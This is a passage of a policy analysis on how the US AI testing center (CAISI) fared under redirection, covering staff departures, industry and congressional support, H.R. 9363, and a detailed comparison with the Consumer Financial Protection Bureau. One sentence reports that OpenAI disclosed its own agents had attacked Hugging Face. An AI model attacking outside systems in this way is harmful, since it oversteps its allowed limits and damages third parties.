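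Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) used a model of public pay and promotion to conclude that agencies whose employees have skills that sell in the private market need quite different personnel policies from other agencies. CAISI's small budget leaves it little room for such policies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that it was especially hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty".

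When the government hires people for tours of duty, it expects them to leave. People who plan to leave after two years have no pension to protect, since federal pensions normally require five years' service. They can also tolerate a leader they dislike for a while, and they have less reason to learn how the government works. Leaving at the end of a planned tour does not show whether someone was protesting.

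Team size matters too. At the 6.2% annual departure rate that Bolton and colleagues report for all federal employees, a team of 12 would lose about three people in four years. If two of those three were its only biologists, the team could no longer run its biology tests.

### Departures from the US center

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February 2025, a year after her appointment (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025). She had overseen the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and she later joined Anthropic. She had also helped write Biden's 2023 order on AI while working in his White House (Whitford, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, 2025). A director so closely tied to one president would normally leave when he did, so her exit is weak evidence of protest.

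Elham Tabassi, whom NIST (2024) quoted as its chief AI adviser when it announced the institute's first leaders, has since moved to the Brookings Institution. The two women went to different kinds of employer, one a company whose models the center tests and the other a think tank that comments on policy from outside government.

The later directors don't fit Hirschman's categories well, because the administration forced out Collin Burns and described Chris Fall's appointment as temporary. The reported move of three senior officials to the White House would take them out of the center but keep them in government.

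Departures among the evaluators themselves are much less well documented, though the threatened dismissals of early 2025 may have prompted some of them. The two former officials who told ABC News about the center's link with the White House asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. They were still using voice after leaving, which is easier for people who no longer have a job to lose. Their caution suggests that complaining openly inside the center is risky, which is one of the conditions under which O'Leary would expect staff to dissent secretly.

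There is no public evidence of quiet resistance at the center, such as an evaluator delaying a report on a Chinese model or deliberately doing a task badly. Resistance may have gone undetected, since outsiders have nothing like the contract records that Spenkuch and colleagues used, and a dozen people would be too few for their statistical methods anyway. White House officials reportedly ordered the 2026 halt in publishing model assessments, so the halt is not evidence of resistance. The names and motives of the people who told reporters about that order are unknown, and they may have been officials in a rival office.

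### Did departures help or hinder the redirection?

A new leader may be glad to see opponents go. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers often encouraged their critics to go into exile, where they caused less trouble. On this reading, Kelly's departure spared Lutnick an argument with the person best able to defend the old mandate, and anyone who left later made room for someone more sympathetic to the new one.

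The other reading is that departures take away skills the new mission also needs. Lutnick's center has to test Chinese models for cyber and biological dangers, and most of the people who know how came to test American ones. Bolton and colleagues similarly argue that presidents in general lose experienced executives just when they are most eager to change policy.

For the director's post, the first reading is plausible but explains little, because Lutnick could rewrite the mandate by himself and could have replaced Kelly if she had stayed. For the evaluators, the choice between readings depends on whether a leader can find replacements. Spenkuch and colleagues suggest that disaffected specialists perform a few per cent worse, at least in contracting. A vacancy reduces performance far more, and the center can't easily outbid an AI company to fill it.

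Early departures did not visibly slow the center's work, since it went on to test more American models than it had in 2024. Any harm is more likely to appear later, as the center takes on new tasks with the same budget and no permanent director. A year after the redirection, Kratsios requested money to recruit testers, which suggests that the White House already sees a shortage of skilled staff as a problem.

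## Supporters in industry and the legislature

Kratsios could tell legislators that the US center needed money, but only they could provide it, and they rarely spend time on a small office unless somebody presses them. In *Power and Administration* (1949), the political scientist Norton Long argued that a statute and a budget are not enough to keep an agency going, because opponents can attack both. He thought American parties were too loosely organized to protect the agencies that carried out their programmes, so agency heads had to find their own supporters.

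Francis Rourke argued in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Public Policy* (1969) that an agency benefits from a large constituency, especially one spread across many congressional districts, but that a small one can be more useful if its members care intensely and act together. The State Department is at a disadvantage because many of the people it serves are foreigners who can't vote. Rourke also warned that an agency that relies on one group may be unable to change course without that group's consent.

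### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether people expect the costs and benefits to fall on a few or on many.

| Wilson's name | Who pays | Who gains | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | Many people, a little each | A small group | Quotas that keep sugar prices high |
| Entrepreneurial politics | A small group | Many people, a little each | The car safety law of 1966 |
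| Interest-group politics | A small group | Another small group | Labour law, with unions against employers |
| Majoritarian politics | Many people | Many people | Social Security pensions |

Client politics usually ends quietly in the client's favour, as Stigler would expect. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest to win, because the people who would lose are organized and the people who would gain are not. Winning normally takes a scandal and someone who can exploit it. Ralph Nader published a book on dangerous cars in 1965, and the public became much more interested after General Motors admitted hiring detectives to investigate him.

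An invented example shows why preventing an AI catastrophe belongs in the entrepreneurial row. Suppose that government testing lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million Americans by 0.1 percentage points, saving an average of 1,000 lives a year. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $13 million, so the public gains about $13 billion, or $38 for each of 340 million people. Suppose the same office also saves five AI companies $4 million each, because customers trust its results. The companies gain far less in total than the public does, but each gains enough to pay for a lobbyist, while a citizen would spend more than $38 worth of time just finding out what the office does.

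The public is also a weak constituency for AI safety bodies because nobody knows who would have died without their work. Coal miners know that mine inspections protect them, and their union defends the inspectors. People whom a safety test saved from a biological attack would not know it, so they would not organize to defend the agency that ran the test. Developers, meanwhile, know how long a strict safety test would delay them.

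Voluntary testing and technical standards are much closer to client politics. Developers get a single office in Washington to deal with and an outside check they can mention to customers, and firms that sell evaluations get work. The center costs each taxpayer about three cents a year, so taxpayers have little reason to object.

When a new leader redirects an agency that does both kinds of work, its organized supporters will defend the part they use. They may save the organization but let its original mission go. Lutnick's changes in 2025 roughly fit this pattern, since he kept the services that companies use and dropped the focus on individual rights. But he also kept the tests for biological and cyber dangers, which protect everyone. The defence and intelligence agencies are an organized constituency for those tests, and Wilson's table does not cover constituencies inside the government.

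### A mission that supporters did defend

Supporters sometimes defend a mission even when most of its benefits go to other people. In 1974 Congress created the Legal Services Corporation, which pays for lawyers to represent poor people in civil cases such as evictions. As governor of California, Reagan had clashed with such lawyers, and in 1981 he proposed ending the corporation's funding. The American Bar Association, the country's largest lawyers' group, campaigned against the proposal. Congress cut the budget by a quarter but kept the corporation. Reagan then appointed board members who disliked its work, and legislators wrote conditions into spending bills to limit what the board could change.

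The corporation's clients had no lobby, but lawyers' associations had members in every congressional district who believed the work was part of their profession's duty. They saved only the representation of individual clients, such as tenants. In 1996 a Republican Congress cut the budget again and barred the corporation's lawyers from bringing class actions, the suits on behalf of many people at once that had most annoyed state governments and businesses.

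For AI testing, the nearest equivalent to the bar association would be a profession or movement that wanted the tests for the public's benefit. Some such groups exist, but they are young and small, and in 2024 they campaigned alongside the companies.

### The letters of 2024

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, led the campaign to establish the institute in law. Gastfriend (2024), in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*, announced a July letter from more than 45 companies, universities and other organizations. Amazon is among the signers of a letter from the two groups that the Senate Commerce Committee has posted. By October the campaign had more than 60 signers, including large technology companies and leading advocates of AI safeguards, according to Americans for Responsible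 Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*.

In the October letter, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) warned that without an institute of its own the United States would "risk letting other countries write the rules". SIIA, the software industry's association, called the institute vital for innovation, competitiveness and national security. Lutnick could have made the same arguments when he redirected it seven months later. Advocates choose arguments that suit their audience, and some signers surely cared more about catastrophe than the letter suggests. But a coalition that had asked for an institute on grounds of competitiveness was in a weak position to object when Lutnick redirected it toward that goal.

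Committees in both chambers advanced bills in 2024. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Scale AI among the endorsers of the House version, which Jay Obernolte sponsored. Congress passed neither bill. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that without a law the institute's scope "could shift or even be eliminated through simple department-level action". Lutnick changed the institute's scope in June 2025.

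It is harder to say whether the campaign saved the body from the second. MacKenzie reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said on the day of the renaming that the body's continuation reflected support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. Carson's group had organized the letters, so he had an interest in believing they worked. No public record shows that a letter changed Lutnick's mind, and he may have kept the office because he found it useful.

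OpenAI continued to support the center after its mission changed. By August 2026, the company had asked policymakers to give the center more money and backing, the Associated Press reported. In June, Sam Altman spent a week in Washington asking for more spending on tests and opposing any requirement that companies get government approval before a release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

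### H.R. 9363

Obernolte tried again in 2026. At a January hearing he said it was unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He valued the center's model evaluations as tools for regulators of specific industries. At the same hearing, Kratsios also supported a law making the center permanent, but he wanted it to focus on standards that would help AI spread.

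Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice what the center gets now. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on specialist hires.

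Both of the committee's leaders were open to more money. Its Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the increase, according to FedScoop. But Babin worried about endangering the bill's later progress, which suggests he expected colleagues outside the committee to be less generous. A unanimous vote for a small sum is also fairly weak evidence of commitment, because an authorization only permits spending, and separate committees decide each year how much an office receives.

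The House Science Committee worked from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The table shows which questions the amendment would settle and which it would leave open.

| Subject | What the text settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The Commerce Secretary must set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST | The law expires after five years |
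| American models | The director must evaluate them | Companies choose whether to sign agreements, and officials define which systems count |
| Models from adversary countries | The director must evaluate them and compare their abilities with American ones | The director picks the points of comparison |
| Publication | Companies must consent before the center releases information they supplied | The director decides whether to publish any evaluation |
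| Staff | Up to 15 specialists on salaries as high as the vice president's | The Secretary chooses them and the director |
| Powers | No authority to regulate | The Secretary may study whether the center should have more authority |

This text fixes the body's mission as well as its existence. A future president could not lawfully order the center to stop evaluating American models altogether, though a director could come close by signing no agreements. But the mission is mostly the one Lutnick chose. The purpose of Obernolte's 2024 bill included evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The matching phrase in U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) refers only to evaluating them. Congress had in effect started from Lutnick's rejection of the old mandate.

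Some members tried to widen the mission. According to the House Science Committee, they added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and a duty to follow trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed the last of these, which is the closest the bill comes to addressing loss of control. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew a proposal for child safety assessments.

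The main Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would restore more of what Lutnick removed. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it in February 2026, and it would have NIST develop standards for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). Its supporters include SIIA and Americans for Responsible Innovation (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*).

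### After the November elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control on 3 January 2027, when every bill the old Congress has not passed lapses. The last recorded step on H.R. 9363 is the committee vote. In August, the bill-tracking site Modern Action showed no later step, and accounts from November mention no vote by the full House.

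Obernolte still hoped to pass a law before the handover. On 24 November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans wanted to approve that summer's AI bill in time, and that it would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That is five times as much as the center would get under H.R. 9363, but it is part of a much larger proposal. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the June draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, which would also stop states from regulating the development of the most advanced models. Under that package, the center's future would depend on whether Congress agrees to override state AI laws, one of the most disputed questions in American AI policy. Trahan has since been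 rewriting the bill that grew out of the draft so that stricter state laws survive, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

The public may be becoming a constituency for prevention. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Obernolte cited the attack at a hearing that week as proof that the center's work was urgent. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

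Public demand for safety would not necessarily help the center either. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and a Republican colleague have introduced a bill that would require reviews of powerful models, but developers would have to open their models to the National Security Agency. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, wants to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator Mark Warner's proposal suits the center better because it would put NIST in charge of testing. The center might therefore end up permanent, well funded and responsible for standards, while another agency takes over its original mission.

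### Support in Britain

Long's argument was about weak parties, so it applies less to Britain. A British government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, so a testing body that the prime minister supports does not need to campaign separately for its budget. The UK institute has had the support of Sunak, Starmer and Burnham, and its funding has grown without a statute. Mint's columnist calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world.

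British ministers also have a reason to protect the institute's testing. Most leading models come from American companies, and early access to them gives Britain some say over a technology it mostly buys from abroad. An institute that only wrote standards would give ministers much less influence. This may be why Narayan lobbied Washington to restore the institute's access. The US center has never needed or received that kind of help.

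Parliament contributes scrutiny more than money or power. Its committees have pressed the institute's director about missing models and questioned the firms' hiring of former officials, and ministers must reply. But Parliament has not given the institute legal powers, and nobody there stopped Kyle from removing bias from its remit. Because the institute's support rests on a few ministers, a prime minister who lost interest could shrink it in a single budget, and it has no American-style coalition of companies to object.

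### A constituency of the companies it tests

The center examines the same companies that want it to survive, and critics can reasonably call this a form of capture. Altman's position in June 2026 illustrates the worry, since a company that asks for generous voluntary testing and no compulsory approval may hope that the testing will make approval look unnecessary. The center would also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about a company whose lobbyists were helping it in Congress.

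Defenders can reply that company support does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture unless it moves policy away from the public interest. Groups that want stricter rules signed the same letters, and the center was a voluntary body before any company endorsed a bill about it. OpenAI's position has also shifted. In September it asked Congress for mandatory rules, including alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. This request is hard to reconcile with a plan to use voluntary testing as a shield, although the company might expect to run some of those evaluations itself.

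The reply defends the letters better than it defends the text of H.R. 9363. The bill's rule on consent has a legitimate purpose, because companies would share little without a promise of confidentiality. But the center can download a Chinese model and publish what it finds without anyone's agreement, while a company that lends it an unreleased American model could argue that the findings rest on information it supplied and so need its consent. The bill would also forbid any federal, state, local or tribal government to use that information to regulate the company, even if it showed that a model was dangerous.

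## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a comparison

The US center lacked so many protections when Lutnick redirected it that its case can't show which would have mattered most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes and enforces federal rules on consumer finance, including mortgages, credit cards and payday loans, is a harder test. It opened in July 2011 and was still young when a hostile president first took control, but Congress had insulated it unusually well.

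The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, gave the bureau a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It also let the director ask the Federal Reserve for whatever money the bureau reasonably needed, up to a cap that rises with wages. No other federal financial regulator gets its money in quite this way. Congress wanted to shield the bureau from presidents and from congressional spending committees, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025) explains.

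### Five leaders

Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, became the first director in January 2012 and built the bureau around enforcement. When Trump took office in January 2017, he had no easy way to dismiss Cordray, who stayed for ten more months and issued rules the administration opposed, including one that limited payday lending. Congress cancelled another of his rules, on customers' right to join class actions, after Vice President Mike Pence broke a tie in the Senate.

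Cordray resigned that November. On his last day he made his chief of staff, Leandra English, the deputy director, because Dodd-Frank lets the deputy act when the director is absent. Trump instead chose Mick Mulvaney, who was still running the White House budget office, and a federal judge refused to block the appointment. As a congressman, Mulvaney had called the bureau a "sick, sad joke" and supported a bill to abolish it. As acting director, he froze hiring, told staff to enforce the law but go no further, and dropped a lawsuit against a group of online payday lenders. He also tried to rename the agency the "Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection", the name in the statute. His successor, Kathy Kraninger, abandoned the idea within weeks.

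Enforcement recovered under Kraninger, whom Trump had chosen from Mulvaney's budget office, but many of her cases in 2020 were small, including a series against lenders that sent veterans misleading mortgage advertisements. Joe Biden asked her to resign on his first day in office. His appointee, Rohit Chopra, brought larger cases, and in the 2023 financial year the bureau received a $1.7 billion penalty from Wells Fargo. Trump dismissed Chopra at the end of January 2025 and a week later gave the job to Russell Vought, his budget director.

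| Leader | In office | New public enforcement actions | Staff | Money from the Federal Reserve, by financial year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordray | January 2012 to November 2017 | 55 in 2015, the peak | 970 in 2012, about 1,650 in 2017 | $518 million in 2013, about $600 million in 2017 |
| Mulvaney (acting) | November 2017 to December 2018 | 11 in 2018 | About 1,500 | About $380 million in 2018 |
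| Kraninger | December 2018 to January 2021 | About 20 in 2019, nearly 50 in 2020 | About 1,500 | Rose each year from the 2018 low |
| Chopra | October 2021 to January 2025 | Roughly 20 to 30 a year | 1,758 in 2024 | $729 million in 2024 |
| Vought (acting) | February 2025 to August 2026 | 1 | 1,069 in July 2026 | Said in 2025 that he would stop asking |

The figures for 2015 and 2018 come from Christopher Peterson, a law professor and former adviser at the bureau, who counted its cases for an advocacy group, the Consumer Federation of America. Both Peterson and the federation criticized Mulvaney, but the cases are public, so anyone can check the count.

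The bureau's budget rose under some directors and fell under others. Dodd-Frank stopped Congress's spending committees from cutting the budget but let the director decide how much to request. A director hostile to the bureau can therefore cut its funding without anyone's approval, which is harder for the head of an ordinary agency to do.

### The attempt to close the bureau

Vought told a Senate committee in July 2026 that his team had found a "weaponized, out-of-control" agency (Vought 2026, *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought*). He has also said he aimed to shut it down, according to Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*. The fullest account of what he did is *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the inspector general that the bureau shares with the Federal Reserve. The bureau's chief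 legal officer declined an interview because of the lawsuits, so the review explains the effects of Vought's decisions better than his reasons for them.

On 10 February 2025, Vought ordered all staff to stop work unless they had written permission to do something urgent. By then the bureau had paused 274 examinations of financial companies and 80 investigations. That week it also dismissed all 182 of its probationary and temporary employees and told almost all its contractors to stop work. In one two-week pay period, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 people on full-time leave.

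The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the bureau's staff, had sued on 9 February, two days after Vought's appointment. Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington halted further dismissals on 14 February, and in March she ordered the bureau to reinstate the people it had dismissed. In April an appeals court allowed the bureau to lay off employees once it had determined that they were not needed to carry out its legal duties. Six days later, the bureau sent notices to more than 1,400 of its 1,623 employees. Its chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, and two other lawyers had concluded that 207 people could do everything the law required. The layoffs would have cut the division that examines banks and lenders from 453 people to 50. Jackson blocked them the day after the notices went out.

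A panel of the appeals court ruled for the bureau in the case in August 2025, but the full court set that ruling aside in December. In March 2026 Vought approved a smaller plan to cut 618 people and keep 556. In June the appeals court declined to let that plan take effect immediately and sent it to Jackson (Law360, *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*). In July the union and the bureau agreed to pause the dispute until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). If the Senate confirms nobody, the pause ends on 4 January 2027.

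The union stopped the mass layoffs, but many employees still left. Staffing fell by 39% between January 2025 and July 2026, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, cited in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. The inspector general counted 575 employees who left by choice or reached the end of a fixed term in the first year. Vought lost in court but still got much of the reduction he wanted through what Hirschman called exit.

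### The work that resumed

Dodd-Frank requires the bureau to run a telephone line, a website and a database for consumer complaints. Vought's orders interrupted this service for about three weeks before staff resumed it because the law plainly required it. Consumers sent about 535,000 complaints in January 2025 and about 897,000 in June 2026.

Dodd-Frank also requires the bureau to examine financial companies and enforce the law against them, but sets no minimum number of examinations or cases. The bureau completed 200 examinations in 2024 and planned 64 for 2026. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it opened one public enforcement action and closed about 40% of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*. Popular Information reports that the one new case, against a company that had failed to account for at least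 $60 million in customers' deposits, ended in a $1 fine. The fine may be weak evidence of the bureau's attitude, since a company that has lost its customers' money usually has no money left to pay a fine.

Vought's team also gave the bureau a new priority, acting against "debanking", the closing of customers' accounts for political or religious reasons, after Trump signed an order on the subject in August 2025. It limited discrimination cases to intentional discrimination against identifiable victims. The bureau reports withdrawing more than a dozen final and proposed rules and nearly 70 guidance documents (CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress*). Its leaders describe this as a return to what the statute allows. Congress did not change the bureau's formal mission, so reading the statute alone would not reveal how sharply the bureau's work changed.

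### Removal protection

The Supreme Court ended the director's protection from dismissal in *Seila Law v. CFPB* on 29 June 2020. Seila Law, a California law firm that the bureau was investigating, argued that the president had to be able to dismiss an official with so much power. Five justices agreed, but the Court left the rest of the bureau's statute in force. Elena Kagan, who had praised presidential control of agencies in her 2001 article, wrote the dissent. She argued that the Constitution lets Congress decide how much independence an agency's head should have.

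Biden was the first president to benefit from the ruling, although Trump's administration had argued against the protection. If the Court had upheld it, Kraninger could have stayed until December 2023, and a successor chosen by Biden could have served until late 2028. Republicans would then have controlled the bureau for most of Biden's term, and Democrats for nearly all of Trump's second term. Instead, the ruling allowed each new president to redirect the bureau almost at once.

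On 29 June 2026, the Court extended the principle of *Seila Law* to multi-member commissions, ruling 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which most independent commissions had relied. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of agencies at will. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept removal protections for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

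*Slaughter* did not directly change the bureau's position, because its director had already lost protection from dismissal in 2020. But it removed an obvious way to restore the bureau's independence. Republicans had proposed for years to replace the director with a five-member commission, and under the older cases Congress could probably have made its members hard to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members before a commission acts. Such a rule would make it harder for a president to get an agency to do something new, but easier to keep it from acting.

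### Funding

In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the main constitutional challenge to the bureau's funding, ruling 7 to 2 that Congress may let an agency draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of approving its budget every year.

The ruling left Congress free to change the formula, and it did so 14 months later. Republicans held both chambers and used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. The first Senate version cut the cap to zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian decided this broke the procedure's rules. The law Trump signed on 4 July 2025 reduced the cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for wages. The new percentage would lower that year's cap from $823 million to about $446 million, roughly what the bureau spent on pay alone in the year after Trump's return.

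Vought also tried to cut off the bureau's funding without Congress. In early 2025 he said that its reserves were large enough and that he would not ask for more. That November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, made the broader argument that there was no money for the bureau to request. Dodd-Frank funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the office interpreted as profits, and the Federal Reserve was then paying more interest than it earned.

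Three district judges rejected the argument between December 2025 and September 2026 (National Law Review, *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*). The latest, Ann Aiken in Oregon, pointed out that the office had deducted only interest and not the Federal Reserve's other expenses. She also thought Congress was unlikely to have made a regulator's budget depend on interest rates. Her ruling was the first to find that the refusal also violated the Constitution (Legal 500 2026, *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds*). The administration had already suspended the policy when she ruled (Hill 2026, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*).

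### Mulvaney and Vought

Mulvaney and Vought make a useful comparison because they had so much in common. Trump appointed both as acting directors while they kept their jobs as his budget director, both disliked the bureau, and the statute gave them nearly the same powers. Yet Mulvaney left an agency that returned to nearly 50 enforcement actions within two years, while Vought left one that had opened only one case.

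Mulvaney's and Vought's use of the funding rule shows their different intentions. For one quarter of the 2018 financial year, Mulvaney requested no money from the Federal Reserve and ran the bureau on its reserves, reducing them by $120 million. Vought also argued at first that the bureau could draw on its reserves, but later claimed that it had no lawful source of money. Mulvaney shrank the staff by not hiring, while Vought tried to dismiss almost nine in ten employees.

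The law had also changed since 2017, when the administration had to wait for Cordray to leave. By 2025 *Seila Law* let Trump remove the director when he chose. The Supreme Court was letting him remove other officials whom statutes protected, though district judges blocked Vought's boldest steps. Vought also had advisers from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's project for cutting the federal workforce, which was encouraging mass layoffs across the government.

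It's hard to say how much of the difference came from intent rather than the legal climate. An official who expects to lose in court may not reveal what he would like to do, so Mulvaney's relative restraint may partly have been caution. He also had only a year, while Vought had almost 18 months and larger reserves to spend. But no new court ruling made Vought attempt to close the bureau, and the statutory protections that had been enough against Mulvaney were not enough against a leader willing to test them all at once.

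### What the protections did

| Protection | What it stopped | What it slowed | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure term for the director | Redirection during 2017 | Nothing after 2020 | Quick dismissal of Kraninger and Chopra |
| Money from the Federal Reserve | Closure through a refusal to request funds | The effect of the lower cap, because the bureau could spend reserves | A director's own cuts, and a new law |
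| Duties written into the statute | The end of the complaint service | Mass layoffs, by giving judges a test to apply | A near halt in enforcement |
| Job protection and a staff union | Mass layoffs, so far | The loss of experienced staff | Resignations |

Only the director's secure term stopped a redirection, and only for ten months. The other protections did more to prevent closure. The US Agency for International Development, which was recognized in statute but depended on yearly appropriations, suggests what might have happened without them. The administration began dismantling both agencies in the same weeks and ended USAID's operations by July 2025. But foreign aid has fewer domestic defenders than consumer protection, so funding probably explains only part of the difference.

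Because the bureau still exists, a later director could reverse much of the redirection. A new director can rewrite priorities and reopen examinations within weeks, as Kraninger and Chopra did after Mulvaney. But some losses are permanent. By August 2025 the bureau had dropped 17 of the 34 enforcement cases under way when Trump returned, 16 of them "with prejudice", meaning it can't bring them again (Mondaq's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts*). It also released Navy Federal Credit Union from an order to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees, according to Popular Information. Rebuilding the staff would take years, because the bureau has suspended its examiner training programme, and would probably require Congress to raise the cap.

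### Late 2026

Vought, who had ordered the layoffs, reached the legal time limit for acting heads on 1 August 2026. Paoletta, the lawyer who had justified the layoffs, had become deputy director in June and took over. Mondaq's *Deputy Director Paoletta Assumes CFPB Acting Director Role* told companies to expect no change in priorities.

Trump's nominee for permanent director, Brian Johnson, told senators in July that he had an "open mind" about how many staff the bureau needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). The Senate Banking Committee approved him on a party-line vote on 17 September (Williams 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). News reports up to early December mention no vote by the full Senate. Nominations still pending when the new Congress meets in January generally have to start again (The Block 2026, *Senate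 panel advances Trump's SEC nominees Johnson and Levine*, about nominees to a different agency). Democrats will then control the Senate, and Jackson will have to consider the smaller layoff plan.

Democratic control of Congress probably won't restore the old mission, because Trump could veto any bill to do so. The law firm Ballard Spahr, in *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), suggests that the bureau could regain its former standing on 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office. In the meantime, the firm expects private lawyers and state attorneys general to bring more of the cases the bureau has abandoned.

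### The bureau and the US center

| | The bureau, February 2025 | The US center, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 13 years | 19 months |
| Statute | Dodd-Frank, with some specific duties | None |
| Funding | Up to $823 million a year from the Federal Reserve | $10 million a year, which Congress controls |
| Leadership | Confirmed by the Senate, but removable at will since 2020 | Chosen by the executive branch and removable at will |
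| Staff | About 1,750, with a union that sued | Around a dozen |
| Allies | State attorneys general, consumer groups and Democrats in Congress | AI companies, advocacy groups and some members of both parties |

The bureau was better protected in nearly every row but lost far more of its work. Vought wanted the bureau to stop most of what it did, while Lutnick wanted the center to keep testing and take on new tasks. Legal protections make it slower and more expensive for a leader to get what he wants, but they don't determine his goals. Lutnick finished his redirection with a single statement, whereas the administration was still in court over the bureau 22 months after Vought arrived.

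Allies also matter. The companies the center tests wanted it to survive, whereas many of the companies the bureau regulates had opposed it since before it opened. But the bureau had allies that could go to court. More than 20 states joined the Oregon case, described in the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026), and argued that losing the bureau's complaint data would damage their own consumer protection work.

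H.R. 9363 would require evaluations of American models but, like Dodd-Frank's requirement for examinations, would not set a number, so a future Commerce Secretary could comply with one evaluation a year. The bureau's complaint service suggests that a narrower duty for the center, such as publishing a report on every major model within a fixed time, would be harder to abandon, although Congress would have to accept less flexibility in a field that changes quickly.

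This comparison covers only two agencies, which differ in size, age and statutory basis, so it can't show how much each difference contributed. The bureau is more than a hundred times larger, so it had a union and enough staff to keep working while a third of them left. The comparison is even less informative about Britain, where a government with a majority in the Commons could repeal a protective law that a president would have to fight over.

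The most important difference is that the bureau regulates companies and the center does not. Regulated companies have a reason to seek the bureau's closure, which may explain much of Vought's hostility. Regulation also makes an agency easier to defend in court, because a consumer whose complaint goes unanswered or a state that loses access to data can show a judge a specific loss. If the center tested a model carelessly, or not at all, its defenders would struggle to find anyone who could prove harm.
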